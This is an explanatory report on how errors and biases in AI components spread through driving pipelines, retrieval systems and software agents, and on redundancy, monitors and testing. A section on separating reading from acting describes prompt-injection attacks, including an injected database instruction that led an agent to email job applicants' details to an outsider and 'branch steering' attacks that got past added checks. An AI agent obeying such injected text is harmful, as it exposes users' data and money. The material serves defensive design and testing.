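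Newer work on robots has measured less of this. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) argues that humanoid robots may attend less to some people because the robots' face and voice recognition inherits known biases, but it does not test this claim. Weiner and Korpan (2026), in *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, tested Google's Gemini Robotics-ER on recordings of people interacting with robots. The model was better than GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model, at detecting a robot's errors and competence, but worse at detailed judgements of social attributes. Weiner and Korpan warn that if a team of robots shares a model, the model's errors could affect many of the team's decisions.

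### Skewed retrieval

A retriever can be biased even if every document it returns is accurate. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) asked language models questions for which either a man or a woman could be a correct answer, such as who is a famous athlete known for breaking records. They subtracted the share of answers about men from the share about women, so −1 means only men and +1 only women. They scored political answers the same way, with −1 for liberal and +1 for conservative.

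They then retrained the embedding model, which is the part of the retriever that converts text into vectors, to favour one side or the other by different amounts. They connected the resulting versions to six language models and found that the bias of the final output followed a straight line:

R = sE + L + ε

R is the bias of the whole system, E is the bias of the retrieved documents, and L is the bias of the language model when it answers without documents. The sensitivity s measures how much of a change in E reaches the output, and ε covers other effects, such as irrelevant documents. From the published scores, s for political questions was roughly 1.0 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.5 with Mistral 7B, so almost all of a change in the documents' political bias reached the output with Llama and about half with Mistral.

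A fair language model doesn't necessarily correct a biased retriever. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between a man and a woman who both fitted an occupation. Llama 3.1 8B was almost neutral on its own, with a score of −0.073, but when it received one retrieved document, its score became −0.8, the same as the retriever's. On political questions, the retriever made Llama less biased. Llama scored −0.72 alone and −0.30 with the retriever, which scored −0.12 itself.

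Both experiments measured answers, but an agent that invites conference speakers would act on the same kind of choice. Retrievers can also have unequal error rates. In the refund example, the retriever omitted the critical notice far more often when customers described the product in their own words. If most of these customers were writing in a second language, they would get more wrong decisions than other customers, even though the retriever received no information about who they were.

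### Whether a later component can correct the bias

If a detector misses a pedestrian, the planner can't make allowances for that person without evidence from another source, such as radar, that does not fail for the same people. If the detector reports the person with low confidence, the downstream rule can narrow or widen the gap in miss rates between groups. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that one general-purpose detector, YOLOv12-X, missed people standing with their legs together 4.6 percentage points more often than people in other stances when detections of any confidence counted. The gap was 15.7 points with a confidence threshold of 0.75, which an integrator might choose to prevent false alarms.

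Retraining the detector does not fully solve the problem either. Fine-tuning a smaller version, YOLOv12-S, on pedestrian images reduced its leg-position gap at the same threshold from 12.6 to 6.8 points. But the gap between people seen from the side and from behind grew from 7.7 to 11.5 points.

Biases in several components can also add up. *RoboView-Bias* (2025) examined MOKA, a robot agent in which one model describes the objects for later modules to find. That model described the same object variously as a "geometric object", a "block" or a "red block", and these inconsistencies combined with a colour bias in the perception stage. Although the experiment involved objects rather than people, it shows why testing each module for bias separately is not enough.

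For retrieval, a correction can work if the integrator measures the bias of the assembled system. Kim and colleagues brought the output close to neutral by biasing the embedding model in the opposite direction, with little loss in search quality. On political questions, the embedding model needed a bias score of 0.04 for Llama 405B, 0.40 for Llama 8B and 0.53 for Mistral. An embedding model that was perfectly neutral, or adjusted for Llama 405B, would therefore have left the Mistral system biased. When a language model had a strong bias of its own and very low sensitivity to the embedding model's bias, no version of the embedding model could make the output neutral.

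Zhao and colleagues instead rearrange the documents after retrieval. They label each document with the group it represents and measure how strongly each position in the list affects a given language model. The predicted bias is

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + b

where E₁ is the average bias of the documents in first place, w₁ is the influence of that place, and b is the bias that remains when the documents are balanced. An algorithm then exchanges some relevance for a result closer to zero. The formula predicted the output well in 17 of 24 settings. It requires group labels for the documents and new weights for each language model. It also balances answers over a whole set of questions, which makes sense only if both answers to each question are equally good. A refund agent should not balance a current policy against an outdated one.

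A language model can hide a bias by declining to answer, because a refusal counts as zero. Zhao and colleagues warn about this, and their figures for Google's Gemma 2 9B show how large the effect can be. Dividing each gender score by the share of questions that the model answered gives the last column:

| Retrieved documents | Score over all questions | Refusals | Score over answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
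| None | −0.032 | 96.8% | −1.0 |
| One | −0.673 | 14.5% | −0.79 |
| Five | −0.418 | 53.6% | −0.90 |

Without documents, Gemma chose a man every time it answered, but it answered only about seven of 220 questions, so it seems almost neutral. With five documents instead of one, the answers it gave became more one-sided, even though the bias seems smaller.

Correcting for bias against a group often requires information about who belongs to it, and the GPT-3.5 experiment shows how a planner could misuse that information. Sometimes a less personal measurement, such as size, is enough. If detectors miss children because they look small, an integrator could accept lower-confidence detections of small objects close to the car without labelling anyone as a child, though this would cause more false alarms.

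### Who can measure what

A supplier can publish miss rates, confidence scores and lengths of misses for each group, under stated conditions. It can also test an image model's associations or an embedding model's bias on a standard collection. But it rarely knows who will walk past the car or what documents the retriever will search. The integrator knows the planned operating conditions, and is the only one of the two that can measure s, choose the threshold and test the resulting actions. The operator learns who is actually there, though its logs will omit anyone the system never detected. To find those people, someone has to independently label a sample of the raw recordings.

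Even a supplier that wants to report results for every group may not have enough examples. The European night images in Li and colleagues' test contained 68 labelled children. If a detector had found all 68, the result would have shown with 99 percent confidence only that it missed fewer than about 6.5 percent of children at night. An operator whose cars drive past schools on winter evenings would need a much lower limit, which would require many more night images of children.

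## Choosing where in the pipeline to put the protection

The retriever in the refund example exceeds its risk budget. With the exposure E, omission rate M and harm rate K from that example, the risk is

B = E × M × K = 0.02 × 0.0138 × 0.5 = 1.38 × 10⁻⁴

against a limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴. Lowering any one of the three factors by about 28 percent would be enough. A better retriever, a second retriever or a monitor would lower M. Passing on uncertainty or restricting the agent's actions would lower K, for instance if staff approval stopped enough wrong refunds to bring the harm rate down to 36 percent. Narrower operating conditions would lower E, because the company could send a little over a quarter of the affected requests straight to staff.

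### Improving the component

Improving the component makes most sense when its errors occur mostly in conditions that someone can identify. Most of the retriever's omissions involve customers who describe a product in their own words, so its supplier knows what to train it on. The acting system needs no new parts, and all other integrators who use the retriever benefit too.

Retraining can also introduce errors. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) retrained a network that classifies internet connections as harmless or as attacks. Its accuracy on 170,603 test cases rose from 97.7 to 99 percent, but it got 784 cases wrong that it had previously got right. They warn that the same could happen to a camera detector that compensates for a weakness in a laser scanner. The detector's average performance would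 improve while the pair became less safe, so an integrator has to retest the pair after each update.

### Adding a second component

Suppose two detectors each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either reports one. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same pedestrian once in a million times. But suppose that a share β = 5 percent of each detector's misses has a cause that affects both, such as low sun. With p as the miss rate of each detector,

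P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 1 in 20,000

Almost all of this comes from the shared cause. Adding a third detector that the low sun also blinds would not bring the figure below 1 in 20,000.

Two detectors can fail together without sharing any parts. Imagine that 1 percent of pedestrians wear dark clothes at dusk, and that each detector misses a tenth of them and nobody else. Each detector therefore misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses at dusk are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or 1 in 10,000.

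*Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) describes a general model of this effect by the reliability researchers Littlewood and Miller. Each input has a difficulty θ, which is the probability that a component built by a given method fails on it. For methods A and B,

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods. It is negative if one method tends to work where the other fails, and the pair then does better than two independent components would. This is the argument for pairing a camera with a laser scanner instead of a second camera.

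Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, use the correlation ρ between two components' errors, which gives P(both miss) ≈ ρp + p². For two detectors that each miss 1 in 1,000:

| Correlation between misses | Both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 |

In one study, pairs of small networks learned to recognise handwritten letters or everyday objects. The correlation between their errors was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks learned from the same images, and 0.57 to 0.66 when each learned from a separate half of the collection. Different architectures made almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.6, a second detector would remove only about 40 percent of the first detector's misses. However, these networks made errors on 9 to 34 percent of images, so the rare misses of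 a good pedestrian detector may be more strongly or more weakly correlated.

Larger models show the same tendency. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 38 language models and found that models that produced outputs in similar ways tended to fail on the same questions, even after controlling for capability. A shared encoder is a more direct common cause. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (2023) searched for different sentences that CLIP encodes as nearly the same vector, and found that those sentences also caused errors in image, video and 3D generators. An integrator who adds a second model with the same encoder should therefore expect a high β.

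Adding a different kind of sensor helps only if it can detect the objects in question. *TransCAR* (2023) reports that the car's radar in one public driving dataset missed 78 percent of pedestrians, partly because it had a narrow vertical field of view. If a camera missed 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, adding this radar would reduce the misses only to about 1 in 1,280, even if the two sensors' misses were independent. Feeding two sensors into one network also doesn't necessarily provide a backup. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) found that networks combining camera and laser data detected nothing when the laser data were missing, even though the camera images were intact.

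A second detector also adds false alarms if either one can trigger the brakes. Requiring both to agree would reduce false alarms but bring back the misses, and a majority vote needs at least three detectors.

Proving that two detectors fail independently takes a lot of data. About 3,000 test cases without a miss would show, at 95 percent confidence, that one detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. But to claim that the pair misses only 1 in a million, the integrator must also show that the correlation is no higher than about 0.001. Showing this takes roughly 3 million cases by Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, about as many as testing the pair directly.

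Safety standards generally require developers to justify independence. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, allows them to split a strict requirement between two components built to less strict levels, but only if they show that the two are sufficiently independent. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, gives engineers a checklist of design features for estimating β in hardware. Neither standard provides a value of β for two neural networks trained on similar pictures. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend measuring the correlation where possible. For conventional software, they report that adding a second, differently built program typically made failure ten to a hundred times less likely. If each program failed 1 time in 1,000, both would fail together between 1 time in 10,000 and 1 time in 100,000, compared with 1 time in a million if their failures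 were independent.

### Monitors

A monitor checks whether a component is likely to be wrong, without necessarily working out the right answer. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-argument templates for autonomous systems in which several *guards* monitor a learned sensor. An environment guard checks for conditions the sensor cannot handle, such as darkness. A health guard checks for signs of trouble inside the model, and a behaviour guard compares its inputs and outputs with fixed limits. If a guard detects a problem, a recovery function slows or stops the vehicle, switches to other sensors or returns the vehicle to its starting point.

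The templates use no machine learning in the guards or the recovery function, because the safety argument relies on these parts more than on the sensor and because engineers can verify conventional software more thoroughly. The arrangement also requires operating limits that are safe, leave the vehicle useful and are simple enough to check. The recovery function must have time to act once the vehicle crosses a limit.

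A guard that reads the same input as the sensor can fail when the sensor does. Suppose glare hides a pedestrian from a camera. A guard that measures brightness could still detect the glare, but one that checks whether the detector's output is plausible would accept a report of an empty road. *Failing to Learn* (2017) describes a monitor that looks for inconsistencies between successive detections. It can notice when a pedestrian disappears for a few frames, but not when the detector never finds the pedestrian at all.

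Some health guards have a similar blind spot. One method in the templates slightly changes the parts of an image that most influenced the label, then checks whether the label stays the same. An unfamiliar object may keep the same wrong label after these changes, so Bloomfield and colleagues say this method needs a separate environment guard. Comparing two networks may not help either. In Gottschalk and colleagues' tests, the networks' errors coincided almost perfectly on the images where they were most confident, although there were probably few such errors.

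The templates suggest either giving the guard a different type of input and its own computer, or stating how much the guard depends on the sensor and lowering the claimed confidence accordingly. For the first option, a car could use GPS and a map to work out where it should see a traffic light, and slow down if the camera finds none. Glare does not affect the map, though roadworks can make it out of date.

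A different sensor also needs to cover the right area. In 2020, Bloomfield and colleagues tested an experimental golf cart that used a laser scanner to monitor the camera's blind spot. In laboratory tests, the scanner sometimes failed to detect an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly. Their fully virtual simulation had not revealed the problem.

Guards can also cause harm. An oversensitive guard may stop a car in fast traffic, and an attacker could trigger it to put the system out of service. Braking automatically on every alarm is impractical if false alarms are as frequent as they were for the monitor in *TRIM* at high recall.

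### Passing on uncertainty and setting limits

A component that passes on its uncertainty lets the planner consider more than one possibility. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that when a detector can't tell whether an object is a bicycle or a pedestrian, the system should keep both possibilities and choose an action that is safe for either. Uber's software, by contrast, worked with one label at a time. Passing on uncertainty doesn't help if the detector reports nothing.

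The integrator also has to check what the uncertainty figures mean in practice. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) estimated uncertainty by comparing several versions of a laser-based detector. According to the paper, the results apply only to the detectors tested, and a product needs tests on data from its own operating conditions.

Limits on actions reduce harm without anyone having to identify the error. A lower speed makes many misperceptions less dangerous, including those in the residual R that nobody has listed. However, these limits make the system slower or less useful, even when perception is correct.

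Narrowing the operating conditions avoids situations that the component handles badly. Zoox did this when it temporarily kept its cars away from active fires. But the system needs a reliable way to recognise when it is about to leave those conditions. A car whose software may not detect smoke can't enforce a rule against driving into smoke without another source of information, such as reports from the fire service.

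### Separating reading from acting

A software agent that needs to read customers' letters and web pages can use one model to read them and another to choose its actions. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this separation in 2023, and Debenedetti and colleagues turned it into a working design, CaMeL, in 2025. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the design, a *privileged* language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan. A *quarantined* model reads the untrusted content but cannot use tools. A conventional program, the *interpreter*, carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks security rules before every tool call.

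Suppose an employee asks the refund agent to handle a customer's letter. The privileged model writes a plan to extract the order number, look up the purchase date and the refund period, and pay the original card if the date is within the period. The quarantined model then reads the letter. If the letter contains an instruction to pay another account, the quarantined model may repeat it, but the plan has no step that would carry it out.

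In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Averaged over five language models, prompt injection succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent with it. The rate fell from 36.1 to 0.5 percent for GPT-4.1, but no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt to a model might still succeed.

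The remaining attacks crossed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, an agent retrieved database records containing a malicious instruction. The coordinating agent included a summary of them in its message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent kept its own planning separate from untrusted data, but that separation was lost when the agents passed messages to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues' version passes instructions and data between agents separately, and it stopped all the attacks in their main test.

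This protection makes agents less useful, because the plan has to anticipate what the agent will find. On 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Separating the messages lowered it by another 3.2 points on average.

Planning blind is even harder for agents that click on a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026), the planner writes a branch for each situation it can predict, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The plans contained about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for a standard set of text-based tasks. An ordinary agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the on-screen tasks. The protected version solved 28 percent of those on the first attempt and 57 percent within five attempts.

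### When the extracted data are false

A fixed plan still depends on the quarantined model's output. In an attack they call *branch steering*, Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, so the agent followed its ordinary branch for closing such notices and opened the attacker's site. They then added two checks, one that compared the screenshot with the page's code and another that used a second model. Different versions of the attack got past each check.

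In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) limit what each branch may do. Their system, COBRA, assigns each branch a list of permitted destinations, tools and values before it reads any untrusted content. It then checks the requests the computer sends out, because the same click can open a picture or confirm a payment. Branch steering succeeded in 65 of 74 tests against Foerster and colleagues' design, which had no such limits. None of 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA.

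COBRA needs detailed information about the sites it uses. When it had only a list of allowed websites, all 14 attacks that misused another function of an allowed site succeeded. It blocked these attacks once it had a description of each site's functions. COBRA also made agents less useful. With Claude Sonnet 5, it completed 38.8 percent of a general set of computer tasks, compared with 51.0 percent for an ordinary agent, with up to five attempts per task.

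An agent can stay within its limits and still act on false data. Suppose a forged policy extends the refund period to a year. The quarantined model reports that period correctly, the plan takes the branch for eligible customers, and the agent pays the right amount to the original card. No limit is broken, but the company has paid a refund it did not owe. Requiring the refund period to come from the official policy collection would stop the forgery but not an outdated official policy, because the rule checks the policy's source, not whether the policy is current.

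The shopping agent has the same problem, because choosing the product in one of Seip and Hein's altered photos breaks no limit. COBRA can't always enforce a price limit either. If the checkout request contains only product numbers, COBRA has to read the total from the screen, where an advertisement may show a different price.

Another option is to ask the user. COBRA asked in 20 of 22 tests where the request left out a critical value, such as a delivery address. When simulated users supplied the value, COBRA completed 10 of 11 ordinary tasks. When they told it to use the address on file, it stopped every time.

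Chu argues that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. But an action limit can contain the damage without detecting the attack. If the refund agent can pay no more than the order's price, and no more than a fixed total each day without approval, the company knows the most it can lose in a day.

### Applying the choices

Cars cannot separate reading from acting the way CaMeL does, because braking has to depend on sensor data. The other choices apply to all three examples, and an integrator will usually need several of them.

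| Choice, and when it fits | Driving pipeline | Web agent | Document agent | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Improve the component** when errors cluster in known conditions | Train the detector on more children and crowded scenes | Train the captioner to include small print | Train the retriever on customers' own wording | Supplier, using the integrator's list of harmful errors |
| **Add a different component** when its failures have other causes | Add a laser scanner that can trigger the brakes by itself | Read the product details from the shop's database | Consult a register of current policies before paying | Integrator |
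| **Add a monitor** when a safe response is available | Slow down if the camera misses a traffic light on the map | Stop if the caption contradicts the shop's database | Stop if a passage has expired | Integrator; supplier for checks inside the model |
| **Pass on uncertainty** when the planner can use it | Send all likely labels and brake if any requires it | Send the photo and a confidence score with the caption | Send each passage's date, author and score | Supplier provides it; integrator builds the response |
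| **Separate reading from acting** when the steps are predictable | Not suitable | Fix the plan before opening the shop's pages | Fix the plan before opening the letter | Integrator |
| **Restrict actions** when errors are hard to foresee | Lower the top speed in poor visibility | Set a spending limit and have the user confirm orders | Pay only the original card, with a daily limit | Integrator builds the limits; operator can tighten them |
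| **Narrow the operating conditions** when the system can recognise the boundary | Keep away from reported fires | Exclude products that the agent must judge by photo | Send products with special notices to staff | Integrator defines them; operator enforces them |

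## Dividing tests between the component and the whole system

Once an integrator chooses its protections, someone has to test whether they work. The supplier can test a detector by itself but usually doesn't have the car's planner. The integrator has the planner but often has neither the detector's training data nor the means to retrain it, so each can answer questions the other can't. Running the quick tests first saves time.

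### Five stages of testing

The supplier first runs *component tests*, which compare the component's outputs with labelled data. The integrator can then use *error injection*, in which a statistical model of the component's mistakes replaces the component and feeds the downstream components. In a full *closed-loop simulation*, the real component processes simulated sensor data. *Supervised field trials* take place on real roads or with real customers, with a person ready to step in, such as a safety driver or an employee who approves each refund. After release, the operator monitors the system in use.

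Later stages of testing are more realistic but slower, and mistakes in them can hurt people. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) needed about four minutes to score a detector on recorded data and three days to test it in a simulated car (*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*).

The requirements can also change at later stages. One engineer told Habibullah and colleagues that his team would probably start with a rough set and learn from real-world testing exactly how the car should behave. The integrator may therefore have to give the supplier a new list of harmful errors after a field trial.

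### Detection scores and driving

In the *EPSM* (2025) tests, standard detection scores averaged over 0.95, although the detector missed highly critical objects in some scenes. Risk-aware metrics address this by counting only errors that belong to a dangerous pattern. A *planner-centric metric* instead uses a planner to identify which errors matter.

The idea goes back to Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. They trained a planner on recorded traffic to predict where a car would be over the next four seconds, as a probability for each 30-centimetre square of road. They then ran it once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, and measured the difference:

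PKL = Σ D(Pₜ ‖ Qₜ), summed over the future moments t

Pₜ is the planner's prediction for moment t from the true objects, and Qₜ is its prediction from the detected ones. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(P/Q) weighted by P, which is zero when the two predictions match. To simplify, suppose the planner can only brake or drive on. With a stopped car ahead, it gives braking a probability of 0.9, but if the detector misses the car, it gives braking 0.1. Then

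D = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 1.76

If the detector misses a parked car behind the vehicle, the two predictions stay the same and D is zero.

Philion and colleagues asked online workers which of two sets of detection errors was more dangerous. In 79 percent of 730 answers, workers agreed with PKL over the nuScenes Detection Score, a standard measure that combines detection with errors in position, size, heading and speed. However, the survey used only scenes where the two metrics disagreed, and some comments suggested that workers had misunderstood the task. It also compared PKL with people's opinions, not with collisions. PKL counts any change of plan as an error, even if the new plan is equally safe.

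Schreier and colleagues did compare scores with collisions. They put 16 versions of laser-based detectors into the same simulated car, with the same tracker and planner, and drove each over 36 routes. The table gives the strength of the correlation between each score and the number of collisions, ignoring its sign:

| Score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|
| Average precision, with nearby objects weighted more | 0.955 |
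| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.903 |
| Average shift in the planned path | 0.770 |
| Shift in the end of the planned path | 0.653 |

*Average precision* summarises precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. The last two scores are planner-centric, and they predicted collisions less well than the ordinary ones. This is evidence against relying on planner-centric scores alone, but Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL itself and used only one planner. Half of their detectors were only partly trained, so the detectors probably differed more in quality than two finished products would. Schreier and colleagues also calculated the scores from the same drives that produced the collisions, so a supplier's score on a separate dataset would probably predict collisions less well. Detection scores are therefore useful for rejecting weak detectors, but an integrator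 choosing between two good ones should test both in the car.

A planner-centric score is also hard for a supplier to publish. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner and that someone must first verify the planner. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) avoids this dependence with simple geometric rules for the detected boxes and checks the resulting score against collision rates in closed-loop simulation.

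Tests on recordings are *open-loop*, meaning the system's choices don't affect what comes next, and they can mislead even when they score the planned path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving methods and found no significant correlation between their average distance from the recorded path and their closed-loop results. A score that combined safety and progress correlated with closed-loop results at 0.90, but still ranked some methods in the wrong order. In *iPad* (2025), versions of a driving model with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed-loop tests, possibly because the other cars in the recordings could not react.

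The system's performance also depends on how the integrator uses the detector. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) used 155 simulated routes to compare setups that ran the same detector on different parts of the camera image. The setup that used the planner to decide where to look had the fewest unnecessary hard-braking events. It also missed significantly fewer cases where braking was necessary than two of the alternatives. The supplier's score for the detector could not have predicted these differences, because every setup used the same detector.

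### Retrieval scores and agents' answers

The usual test of a retriever gives it a fixed question and measures how high it ranks the relevant passages. In an agent, the language model writes the searches, reads the results and often searches again. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, tested retrievers both on their own and inside an agent. In the agent test, GPT-5-mini searched three times for each of 175 questions, and GPT-5 graded its answers from 1 to 5.

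| Retriever | Ranking score alone, out of 100 | Quality of the agent's answers |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-Reasoner-8B | 68.0 | 4.31 |
| DIVER-4B-1020 (newer version) | 63.7 | 4.16 |
| DIVER-4B (older version) | 59.9 | 4.29 |
| BM25 (word matching) | 40.3 | 4.12 |

The newer DIVER ranked passages better than the older version but led to slightly worse answers. BM25 nearly matched it because the agent's follow-up searches contained specific keywords. The reversal between the two DIVER versions is weak evidence, since their answers scored 4.43 and 4.46 when the agent could decide how often to search. Changing the agent from GPT-5-mini to Qwen3.5 had a clearer effect, moving the newer DIVER from second to seventh place on a measure that combines answer quality with the number of searches.

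Large differences between retrievers do seem to carry over. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), replacing BM25 with a stronger retriever improved accuracy for every agent tested.

An agent rarely finds what its retriever misses. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), agents looked for papers that could inspire new research. The retriever's first 100 results contained 70 percent of the right papers, and the agents found almost none of the others. Two agents kept only 57 and 48 percent of the right papers from those results in their own top results, so they delivered about 40 and 34 percent of all the right papers. Testing only the retriever would not have shown how many of the right papers the agents left out after it had found them.

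In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), whether an agent retrieved the key evidence usually determined whether it answered correctly. On 366 questions where some agents retrieved that evidence and others did not, those that did were right 73.8 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent for the others.

The company with the refund agent should therefore record the searches its language model writes and test the retriever on them, because customers' original questions may be worded differently. It should also check separately whether the critical notice arrived and whether the payment was right. In *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), which tested software agents whose runs contained 195 faulty steps, checking only the final output caught 41 percent of those steps, while checking every step and its links to earlier steps caught 89 percent.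 The first figure is low partly because a check of the final output can't catch a faulty step that left the output intact. But if the refund agent misses a notice and pays the right amount by luck, it may pay the wrong amount next time.

### Injecting realistic errors

*PEM* builds an error model from a real component, the perception software of the open-source driving system Apollo. The study ran this software on 1,000 recorded scenes with labelled objects. It matched each real object with Apollo's report of it, if there was one within ten metres, and noted any miss or position error. It then grouped the objects by distance, direction and visibility. For each group, it fitted a two-state Markov chain to the misses and estimated the size of the position errors. In a simulator, it applied random errors with these properties to the true objects and passed the result to Apollo's planner.

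The researchers ran each test 500 times and counted how often the car came within a metre of an obstacle. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, this happened in 99.2 percent of runs that used the errors of a camera-only system and in none that used the errors of a laser-only or combined system. The camera-only system's position errors kept the planner from recognising the coming collision. Comparing recall would not have revealed this problem, because the camera-only system detected the pedestrian about as often as the others.

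Integrators should also run the planner with perfect input. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, the simulated car failed even without perception errors in a test with a pedestrian standing in the road, so a better detector would not have helped. When the car followed another vehicle, more frequent detection reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75 percent, and the length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. Brief tracking losses were more dangerous when a pedestrian was crossing, because each loss made it harder to estimate the pedestrian's speed and predict the crossing.

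As in the stopped-car example, sampling errors independently in each frame would hide most of the danger from long gaps in detection. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) gives the example of a detector that is 99 percent accurate and processes 20 images a second. If a crash requires a full second of misses and the misses are independent, its probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. If the detector still missed 1 percent of frames, but in runs averaging half a second, the probability of missing every frame in a given second would be about 1 in 740.

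Independent draws also leave out causes that affect several objects or sensors at once, such as a low sun that hides both a pedestrian and a traffic light.

Even a model with realistic persistence contains only the kinds of error that its builders recorded. The one in *PEM* starts from real objects, so it never reports a car that isn't there. Its labels came only twice a second, so it can't represent very short gaps accurately. *PEM* also acknowledges that proper validation would require physical tests.

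End-to-end systems have no object list to inject errors into, so testers can corrupt the sensor data instead. *Lost in Fog* (2026) applied eight kinds of corruption to 1,996 driving scenes, but could not count collisions because the tests were open-loop.

For the refund agent, the company could remove the critical notice from the retriever's results and count the wrong payments. This measures the harm rate K, which the earlier example assumed to be 50 percent. The company should remove the notice mainly for requests that customers phrase in their own words, because those are the ones where the real retriever omits it. For the shopping agent, the company could replace accurate captions with mistakes the captioner has made on similar photos.

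### How many tests are enough

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, this probability must be no more than 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
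|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

The trials have to resemble the operating conditions, and successive video frames don't count as separate trials. If each approach to a stopped car lasts 55 frames, 3 million frames contain only about 55,000 approaches. If the vehicle encounters 80 stopped cars an hour, 3 million approaches would take 37,500 hours of driving.

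It takes even more runs to measure a rare failure rate precisely. Innes and Ramamoorthy calculate that ordinary simulation would need 10 billion runs to estimate a rate of one in a million to within about 1 percent. They instead use *importance sampling*, which makes misses more common in the simulation and gives each crash less weight to compensate. Their ordinary simulation produced no crashes in 10,000 runs, while their method produced 52 in 100 and estimated a crash probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. But their error model doesn't take the previous frame into account. If real misses last longer than the model implies, the estimate will be far too low, however efficient the sampling is.

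When direct testing would take too long, the integrator has to divide the claim into parts. Suppose a car fails only in low sun, which occurs in 1 in 1,000 approaches. To show that the car fails in fewer than one in a million approaches overall, the integrator needs about 3,000 low-sun approaches without a failure, instead of 3 million approaches of all kinds. The integrator must then argue for the rest of the claim, including the frequency of low sun and the assumption that other conditions cause no failures.

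Oboril and colleagues' motorway model provides another way to divide the tests. Demonstrating a rate of one collision in a million hours would take about 3 million hours of driving without a collision. If one severe perception error in five coincides with a dangerous situation, the car can make at most five such errors in a million hours to meet that target. Showing this takes about 600,000 hours without a severe error, and testers can look for errors in recordings instead of waiting for collisions. That is still a lot of driving, and the factor of five relies on the model's independence assumption.

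### What to repeat after a change

In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) improved a model that estimates distance from a pair of camera images, reducing its average error from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained a car detector that uses its output, and the detector's average precision dropped from 39.9 to 38.8 percent. The new distance model was better within 20 metres but worse farther away, where most of the cars were.

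The average precision of one of two pedestrian detectors fell further, from 34.4 to 27.6 percent, even though the test included only people within 20 metres. Its training data also included more distant people, whose shapes had probably become noisier. When Wu, Guo and colleagues trained the detector only on nearby people, the new distance model raised its average precision from 30.5 to 34.2 percent.

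After a supplier changes a detector, the integrator should run the old and new versions on the same recordings to find objects that only the new one misses. It then needs to refit the error model, because the new detector may miss fewer objects but miss each one for longer. It should also recheck confidence thresholds, repeat the closed-loop tests and try the new version on a few supervised vehicles before updating the rest. If the company changes its retriever's embedding model, it also has to convert all its documents to vectors again, since vectors from different models are not comparable. If the integrator changes only the planner or language model, the supplier's component tests remain valid, but the planner-centric scores and error-injection results do not.

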